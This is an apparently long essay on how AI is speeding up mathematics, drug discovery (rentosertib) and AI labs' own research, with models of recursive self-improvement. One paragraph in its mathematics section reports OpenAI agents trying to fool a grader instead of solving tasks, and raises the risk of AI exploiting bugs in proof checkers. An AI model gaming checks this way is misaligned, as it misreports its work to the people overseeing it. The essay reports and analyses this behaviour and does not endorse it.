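An elliptic curve is the set of points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Number theorists look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), because 5² and 3³ − 2 are both 25. They can use this point to find others. For example, the line that just touches the curve at (3, 5) meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), which also satisfies the equation exactly. Every whole-number or fractional point on this curve can be found from (3, 5) by similar steps, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting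 points, and so on.

Curves of high rank are hard to find. Mathematicians took more than 18 years to get from rank 28 to rank 29, which they reached in August 2024 (Bischoff, *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*). In September 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. A month later Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, Mastodon, 2026).

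Elkies found the rank-28 curve in 2006. He started with a surface made up of infinitely many elliptic curves of fairly high rank, then searched it for curves of even higher rank.

These records are the easiest of the three results to check. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the curve, which has a 71-digit coefficient, and lists 32 points on it. Anyone with a computer can check that the points satisfy the equation and use a standard calculation to confirm that they are independent.

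Claude's part was probably close to carrying out assigned steps, since people had already worked out ways to search for such curves. It did somewhat more than that, because Alpöge and Howell gave it a fairly simple prompt and left many of the details to it, though both knew the field well. Jason Crawford argued that AI could speed up invention without having an original idea, by making large searches easy, and the curves fit his description. But more record curves can't answer the main question in this field, which is whether ranks can grow without limit, and answering it will take a new idea.

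### Why mathematics suits AI

A mathematician can find out within hours whether a proof written in Lean is correct, while a corn breeder has to wait a growing season to test a promising cross and a drug company needs years of trials. A false proof also harms nobody, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Companies can use the same check in training by rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its work. Most of what a mathematician needs to know is in writing, and nobody has to build or buy anything to test a theorem.

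OpenAI's agents were also rewarded for passing a check, which led them to try to fool a grader in July instead of solving their tasks. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug in Lean. Breitner hasn't seen an AI do this unasked, but researchers found many more bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026 than before, partly because AI had become so good at finding them. Checkers that have been proved correct, such as con-leche, are a much better safeguard than most fields could have.

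AI can also speed up the checking of proofs written by people. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, Vakil reported about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

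The speed of progress under these conditions surprised nearly everyone. In June the best model solved six or seven of ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date.

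Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work on "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. The word "definitely" limits this claim. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, but a test of a new battery or teaching method is slow and often ambiguous, and people may disagree about what counts as success.

### Choosing which problems matter

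People posed all three problems, and people decided that AI should work on them. But AI systems do choose smaller problems along the way, since a proof of 17 million lines contains many intermediate results, and somebody or something has to decide which ones to prove. So the line between solving a problem and choosing one is not sharp.

But Aaronson and Ambainis made a different sort of choice in 2009. They wanted to know what quantum computers can do, and they found a statement about polynomials that would answer the question. Some mathematicians then built their research around that statement without caring much about quantum computing. None of the three results shows AI choosing a question that other people come to care about in this way. A quick automated check helps AI with proofs, but no program can determine within a day whether a question was worth asking. The models that designed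 useless tests of AI for METR had the same weakness.

AI has upset some experts' expectations about the answers to existing questions. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes a result about multiplying two square grids of numbers. With the method students learn, doubling the size of large grids means eight times as much work. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven times as much, and many researchers believed the best possible figure was close to four. On 24 November OpenAI proved that it is about 4.8, which answered a question more than fifty years old. Aaronson had always doubted the popular guess, but he hadn't expected anyone to disprove it so soon.

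### How mathematicians and progress writers reacted

One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for many problems even a good approximate answer is too hard to compute. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She sent him her first impressions that night, and he published them on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She complained that the paper was so badly written that she needed AI to read it, and that its main construction was "alien craziness". The construction's strangeness is also evidence that AI can produce an idea unlike the ones experts had been trying. She could imagine a future that is "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision, whose ideas AI would help to check and carry out.

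Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June, says that credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that the model had used difficult mathematics by humans, but that no human deserved credit for the solution. Quanta Magazine points out that the declaration makes sense if AI is another tool, since nobody lists a calculator as a co-author, but that credit is harder to assign if AI makes discoveries itself. OpenAI lists the company as the author of its papers, Anthropic lists Claude, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

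David Holmes, who helped to write the declaration, points out that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and answered questions afterwards. AI can now do the first of these for some problems, but it can't be embarrassed by an error. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get its $1 million. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as quoted by Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

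Mowshowitz thinks people should expect far more from AI than they did, but he warns against expecting too much. P versus NP is perhaps the most important open question in computer science. After the Riemann proof, bettors raised the chance that someone would settle it before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

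Yudkowsky argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis removed an excuse for dismissing AI's mathematical results. People could say that the famous problems AI had solved earlier happened to be easy for it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem they had most often named in advance as a warning sign. The point has some force, though Alpöge's guidance makes the proof a less pure test of AI than Yudkowsky suggests.

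A supporter of the normal-technology view could accept all of these proofs and reply that a theorem is only an invention, which may take decades to affect the economy. That reply fits the Aaronson-Ambainis result, which changes no existing machine. It fits mathematicians' own work less well, because they had no factories to rebuild or regulators to satisfy and have adopted AI very quickly. About half of all new mathematics papers now disclose that AI contributed, and Quanta Magazine considers that count an underestimate.

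In their joint statement of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as a science, PSI's system made such a discovery about a year after the statement. They could still be right about sciences that depend on experiments.

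## Rentosertib, a drug found with AI

Testing a drug takes longer than checking a proof in Lean, because people have to take the drug for months while doctors measure its effects. Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further in testing than any other drug for which AI both picked the biological target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, identified the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030.

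The disease is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs and breathing gets harder. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Two drugs that reached the market in 2014 slow the decline but don't reverse it.

### Choosing a target and designing a molecule

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, called the drug's target, and changing what it does. A company that picks the wrong target may not find out until the drug fails in patients years later.

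*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico chose the drug's target. Its software, PandaOmics, combined measurements of patients' lung tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. Several algorithms scored each gene, and the software merged the scores into a ranked list. Insilico's staff limited the search to certain families of proteins and filtered for new targets that a small molecule could reach. The protein TNIK ranked first. Cancer researchers already knew it well, and earlier papers had linked it to processes that cause scarring, but nobody had studied it as a way to treat this disease.

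A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. Researchers had already mapped TNIK's shape. Insilico's team chose a pocket in the protein to block and specified where a molecule should attach, and the program generated structures to fit. The team made and tested some of these. Early versions bound strongly to TNIK, but they barely dissolved, and laboratory tests suggested that the liver would break them down too fast. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib.

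So AI proposed the target and the molecule, while people chose the disease, set the limits of the search and ran the experiments. Insilico's two patents on the drug don't help to divide the credit. The law firm Steptoe points out that they name only human inventors, but an American court had ruled in 2022 that only people can be inventors.

Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for preclinical development. The company gives the usual time as two and a half to four years, and the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five. These are comparisons with industry averages, since nobody ran the same project without AI. The first human trial began about 30 months after the project started.

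### What happened in patients

A Phase 1 trial first tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers. The Phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. For 12 weeks, 17 patients took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day.

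The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. According to *AI Meets IPF*, the trial team's own account, patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml. A change of about 80 ml is enough to matter to patients.

The groups were too small to establish that the drug works. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 250 ml. One placebo patient's two readings before treatment differed by more than 600 ml, and an error that large in one of 17 people would change the group's average by about 35 ml.

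The trial was designed mainly to test safety, and its safety results were reasonably good. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital where trial leader Zuojun Xu works, reports that the most common side effects were mild to moderate diarrhoea and abnormal liver function. Each affected 14.8% of patients, and all side effects went away when patients stopped taking the drug. Drug Discovery and Development reported that liver problems and diarrhoea were also the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Xu said that larger trials would have to confirm the findings.

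### Moving with the traffic

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last and largest test before approval. The trial, also led by Xu, will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks.

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters in July that AI greatly speeds up the work before trials, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's schedule, which runs for four years from the first patient to approval:

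| Step | Planned time |
|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 months |
| Treating the last patient to enrol | 12 months |
| Getting first results | 1 month |
| Applying for approval | 3 months |
| Waiting for the decision | 6 months |

Only the 12 months of treatment depend directly on how fast the disease progresses. Finding patients takes more than half of the time, even with about 50 sites recruiting.

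The company has saved some time without AI. It skipped Phase 2b, a larger test of whether a drug works and at what dose, and went straight to Phase 3 in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. That makes Phase 3 riskier, because the evidence of benefit so far comes from small groups over 12 weeks.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then becomes

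1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The first term in the brackets, 1 − p, is the part that still takes as long as before, and p/s is what remains of the part that AI speeds up.

Suppose a drug programme lasts twelve years and discovery takes up a quarter of that time. These figures are only illustrative, since real programmes vary a lot.

| Speed of discovery | Discovery | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
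|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3 years | 9 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 years | 9 years | 10.5 years | 1.14 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.3 years | 9 years | 9.3 years | 1.29 |
| Instant | 0 years | 9 years | 9 years | 1.33 |

Even instant discovery makes the programme only a third faster. Going from discovery that is twice as fast to discovery that is instant would take an enormous improvement in AI, but would save only another year and a half. Karnofsky's example of research going five times as fast uses the same formula, with p at 80% and s infinite. In AI research, the slow step may be getting enough computing power.

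Rentosertib fits the second row fairly well. If discovery would otherwise have taken two and a half to four years, AI saved one to two and a half years. On Insilico's schedule, the drug would take almost eleven years from target to approval, so AI would make the whole programme about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

This supports the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays wherever progress depends on experiments on people. Here, patients, trials and regulators take up most of the time, as they did when earlier tools sped up laboratory work. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman expects a repeat of the productivity paradox Solow noticed with computers. AI may be a new method of invention, as cross-breeding was, but researchers would still have to wait for results.

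The formula also gives the progress movement a stronger reason to push for drug trial reform, one of its older causes, because once discovery is quick, almost all the time left to save is in testing and approval.

### Better candidates

Someone who thinks AI is different in kind can accept the formula and reply that it describes how long one successful drug takes. Most drugs fail, so the number that reach patients also depends on how many good candidates enter trials.

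If half of candidates pass Phase 1, 30% of those pass Phase 2, and 60% of those pass Phase 3, nine in a hundred reach patients. If AI doubled the Phase 2 rate to 60%, 18 in a hundred would reach patients, though each drug would take as long as before. AI could also help redesign trials, for instance by searching medical records for suitable patients, which might shorten those 26 months of enrolment.

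AI-found drugs have a mixed record so far. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of cancer treatments, cites an analysis of AI-found molecules up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded, compared with an industry rate of 40 to 65%. In Phase 2 only about 40% succeeded, though there were few cases. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a drug, while Phase 2 begins to test whether it treats the disease. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate without yet being better at choosing targets, and choosing a wrong target is more expensive than designing a poor molecule.

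Some prominent candidates have also disappointed. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach was weak.

Insilico Medicine says that by July it had nominated 31 drug candidates and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials. But testing each additional candidate requires patients and doctors. If AI produces ten times as many candidates without improving their chances of success, queues for trials will get longer.

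### Amodei's tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei, whose list of obstacles Crawford cited, accepts that such limits exist and still expects very fast progress. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help if it has run out of planes. He proposes asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a task and what gets in the way once intelligence is plentiful. The obstacles he lists include the speed of biological processes in cells and animals, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and habits, and physics.

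He then argues that more intelligence would help biology a great deal. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

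Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, producing 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He doubts that it could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of others. But many discoveries are independent, so AI could work on them at the same time.

For patients to benefit within the decade, trials would have to speed up too. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because small benefits take large trials to detect. Doubling a drug's effect does cut the number of patients needed to detect it to about a quarter. At the planned rate, Insilico would need less than seven months to enrol 80 patients, instead of 26 months to enrol 320.

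Those 80 patients would still need a year of treatment, and a trial that small would usually miss a side effect that harms one person in 500. Amodei's example of speed, the nine-month approval of COVID vaccines, is a favourable one because the virus was spreading fast and researchers soon had enough infections to compare. Lung scarring, by contrast, progresses over years. He hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will eventually reduce the need for repeated trials. That is possible, but proving that they can would take years.

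Rentosertib is weak evidence against Amodei, because he describes a different kind of AI from the one that found it. PandaOmics ranked targets, whereas he imagines AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots that run them. Insilico chose TNIK three years before ChatGPT came out, and any drug approved in 2030 will mostly be evidence about the AI of a decade earlier.

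### Whether AI could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will speed up science unless scientists change how they work. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. They cite a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, both familiar to the progress movement. Scientists in the survey compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people and money had gone into research.

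Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the large number of papers is part of the cause. Researchers can read only so much, so they stick to work that is already famous, and universities reward them for publishing often. If so, using AI to write papers faster is like adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a toll booth. AI also makes it easier to make mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor count more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors from machine learning, most of them published before chatbots.

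They add that accurate predictions can lead people to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements well, and they added another small circle to their model whenever a prediction failed.

Later research supports part of this. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study in which scientists who used AI published more and were promoted sooner, but their work concentrated on fewer questions. The study found a correlation, so AI may not have caused these differences.

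The argument applies better to papers than to drugs. A scientist can build a career on papers that turn out to be wrong, but a company can't normally sell a drug that fails its trials. Still, PandaOmics learns partly from published papers, so it could reproduce their errors and fashions. Insilico checked the software by training it on older data and seeing whether it picked targets that drug companies later took up. A system could do well on that test by predicting which targets would interest drug companies, whether or not the drugs worked. Filtering for new targets helps counter this, and TNIK was an unusual choice for lung scarring.

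### Which trial data would decide

Rentosertib's Phase 3 result won't settle the dispute, because drugs found without AI also succeed, and a failure might mean only that TNIK was the wrong target.

Comparing Phase 2 success rates between AI-found drugs and other drugs for similar diseases would be far more informative. The normal-technology view predicts little difference. If AI raised the rate from 30% to 60%, researchers would need about 40 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI raised it only to 40%, they would need about 350.

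Another test is how long AI-found drugs take to get from their first human trial to approval. Rentosertib will take about eight years on its current schedule, and if later drugs take as long, this stage will still be a bottleneck. Amodei will have been right that AI can find ways around the limits if the time falls to two or three years across many diseases without regulators accepting weaker evidence. A project that starts now with the latest models and keeps to rentosertib's pace will finish Phase 2a in the second half of 2031.

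## AI laboratories automating their own research

AI laboratories experiment on software, so they can get results faster than a drug company, which has to wait for patients to get better or worse. Researchers change how a model learns, train a small version, and often know within days whether the change helped. If AI could do this work, each improvement to the AI would also make it better at AI research.

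### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing, published his argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

The first step is true by definition, but a later one may fail because a better machine may also be harder to improve. Suppose each generation works twice as fast as the last but needs four times as much work to find the next improvement. Each generation then takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows even as the machines improve. Yudkowsky, who has probably done more than anyone to spread Good's idea, quotes it at the start of a paper on what happens when intelligence is used to make more intelligence. He treats the answer as an open problem. Cunningham, Althoff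 and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also find that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if AI can't speed up some necessary step.

Good also assumed a more capable machine than his argument needed, since one that surpassed people only at AI research could start the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the software might improve faster and faster while the economy hardly changes, because the AI is superb at tuning training runs and mediocre at most other work.

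### Lathes, chips and language models

One objection is that technologies have always helped to improve themselves. Around 1800 the English toolmaker Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut unusually accurate screws. A screw guided each lathe's cutting tool, so a better screw made a better lathe, which could cut a better screw. For decades engineers have used computers to design chips, which now contain too many billions of transistors for any team to place by hand. Jason Crawford sees loops like these as driving all progress, since technology creates wealth, which pays for research, which produces more technology. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost every technology is self-improving if the term means that a technology contributes to its own improvement.

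So feedback alone doesn't set AI apart, but people did the thinking in all of these earlier loops. Maudslay had to notice what was wrong with a screw, and engineers had to come up with the ideas for new transistors even when they had faster computers. The loops were also slow. A new generation of chips, for example, has typically taken about two years and needs new factory equipment. Unlike any earlier loop, an AI laboratory's could in principle run without human researchers, and it could complete a cycle in months.

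Part of the dispute is over terms. METR (2026) noted in July that people use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three senses. Some, including Elon Musk, mean any feedback from AI's abilities to its development. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic mean a system that improves itself with no human help. No company's AI yet meets the strictest definition. The loosest, if extended beyond AI, would include Maudslay's lathe. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if a laboratory stopped adding people and chips.

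### When the loop speeds up

A small model gives the condition. Let A be the quality of a laboratory's AI software, measured so that software twice as good does research twice as fast. Let K be all the research done so far, and suppose that

A = K^r

The number r measures how much software improves as research accumulates. Doubling the total research makes the software four times as good if r is 2, but only 1.41 times as good if r is 0.5. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, K grows at the rate A.

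For A to double, K has to become 2^(1/r) times as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI does it at twice the speed. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

| r | New research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for successive doublings |
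|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings take only 41 months in total, so the equation gives infinitely good software by then. Real software can't be infinitely good, so r would have to fall at some point. When r is 0.5, four doublings take 15 years.

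Good's explosion therefore requires r above 1. A laboratory could automate its research completely and still see progress slow down. It could also get a large jump in speed without an explosion, because thousands of tireless AI researchers had replaced a few hundred people.

Speed and acceleration are easy to confuse in real data too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a laboratory whose improvements carry over from one development cycle to the next. Very productive researchers can make its progress fast even when that progress isn't self-reinforcing. Progress can also become self-reinforcing before anyone can see it accelerate. If companies learn from each other, the whole industry can reach that point before any single company does.

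The value of r can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as speeding up the small programs that do a chip's arithmetic. If those programs already use half of what the chip can do, AI can make them at most twice as fast. Growth would then speed up only until the easy gains ran out.

### Estimates of r

Economists estimate r from the years when people did the research, because nobody can measure it directly until a laboratory hands all its research to AI, and none has. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

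Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that AI software became three times as efficient each year, so the same result needed a third of the computing power. They assume that research effort, which combines staff and computers for experiments, also tripled each year. That makes r equal to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, which is the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

The estimate of r is very sensitive to the inputs. Another estimate they cite, that efficiency grows tenfold a year, would make r about 2.1. A third is that the efficiency of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grows only 2.5-fold a year in the largest models, which would make r about 0.8. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now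 growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency isn't, r is below 1.

Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, are more inclined to expect an acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. Their simulations also give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one, and about a 20% chance that ten years would. Most of the uncertainty in these results comes from the input ranges Davidson and Houlden chose, and the simulations can't narrow down the value of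 r.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to a laboratory's research effort. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% a point. They estimate the gain at about 9% a point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by only half, and each round of improvement would contribute less than the last. They call the calculation very rough and think the figure has been rising. They made the calculation in September, before METR reported what it had found at Anthropic.

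### Whether fixed computing power stops the loop

Human and AI researchers both need computers to test their ideas, so having more ideas may not help much if the computers are already busy. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that if thinking and experiments are complements, so that each is of limited use without the other, an acceleration driven by software would last only until experiments ran short. Epoch knew of no good estimate of how complementary the two are in AI research, but it pointed to other parts of the economy, where complements are common, and cited a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing.

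Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At 1, extra labour always speeds up the work, though by less each time. Below 1, there is a ceiling. The manufacturing study put the number at about 0.7. Suppose that thinking and computing matter equally at first and that the laboratory gets no new computers:

| Research labour | Speed of research if the elasticity is 1 | Speed of research if it is 0.7 |
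|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5 times |

If the manufacturing figure applies, a laboratory with infinitely many AI researchers would do five years of research in one. That would be an extraordinary speedup, though not an explosion.

There is good reason to doubt that the manufacturing figure applies. The formula is symmetrical, so it also implies that a fixed number of researchers with unlimited computers could work at most five times as fast. Yet the computing power available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred million-fold since 2012, far more than the number of researchers, and laboratories still spend heavily on more. Nearly all of that growth is unlikely to have been useless. But experiments have grown along with the models, so the same amount of computing power covers a smaller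 share of an experiment in 2026 than it did in 2012.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the only direct attempt to measure how easily computing can replace researchers at AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see whether the laboratories bought more computing in place of people when it became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. In their basic model, researchers and computers could replace each other easily. When they accounted for the fact that useful experiments must grow with the size of the newest models, the two became strong complements. With four companies and ten years of data, they couldn't tell which model was right.

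### Google DeepMind's steady progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and investment in its organisation. In an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

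The two statements conflict less than they seem to. If Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps to build its successors, that help could account for much of each year's gains while the index kept rising at the same rate, because ideas get harder to find and a laboratory may need more help every year to keep its pace. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, and a chief executive has reasons to make his company's models sound impressive.

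The 88% figure shows that people are still involved, but it's a poor measure of speed because it counts a change that someone approved in a minute the same as one that took a week. If AI cut the time people spend on each change from a week to a minute, the work would go much faster and the figure would stay at 88%. The steady index is better evidence, since it measures what the laboratory achieved, but it doesn't show how fast progress would have been without AI.

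### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR reached a very different result at Anthropic, where its staff spent months with internal data and interviewed researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck likely to stop it in the next year.

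Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping its competitors. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally, and the growth of computing power hasn't changed, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their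 experiments. If labour and computing matter equally there, with an elasticity of 1, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times at the start, and thinks it is about ten times by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

She compares this to letting every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would do much less, since they would have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to her figure.

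Staff are not very good judges of this, though. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

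Counting code avoids that problem, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic has reported that each engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR considered a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, and whose projects each need a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and so would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that something else changed too. AI may have sped up the other work, or researchers may be writing far more code for each useful result. One comment on Kwa's post describes the second possibility, saying that people can try out more ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

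The acceleration on the index could be explained without self-improvement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous AI blogger points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April of that year. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain a year later. METR replies that various causes may have started the acceleration but AI has probably kept it going, though its reasons for thinking so are redacted.

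I find nostalgebraist's explanation hard to dismiss on the public evidence. METR saw much more than the public did and had expected less acceleration than it found, so I'm inclined to trust its conclusion somewhat. But that conclusion is about how much AI helps, and doesn't settle whether r is above 1. Anthropic was also adding people and chips, so the year didn't test a loop running on its own.

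Tom Davidson of Forethought draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Anthropic's progress doubled although its computing power for training didn't grow any faster. He takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour hardly helps, but not against a milder one, on which fixed computing power limits research to several times today's pace. The two are hard to tell apart so far. In the table above, ten times as much labour makes research 3.2 times as fast on one assumption and 2.4 times as fast on the other, and the estimates from Anthropic are too rough to show which is right. Davidson writes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

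Anthropic told investors it might soon meet a threshold of working at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks that, by METR's account, Anthropic has already met it.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement on 22 November. During pretraining, a model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity converts this loss into the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to choose between. If p is always 50%, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, and if p is always 25%, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

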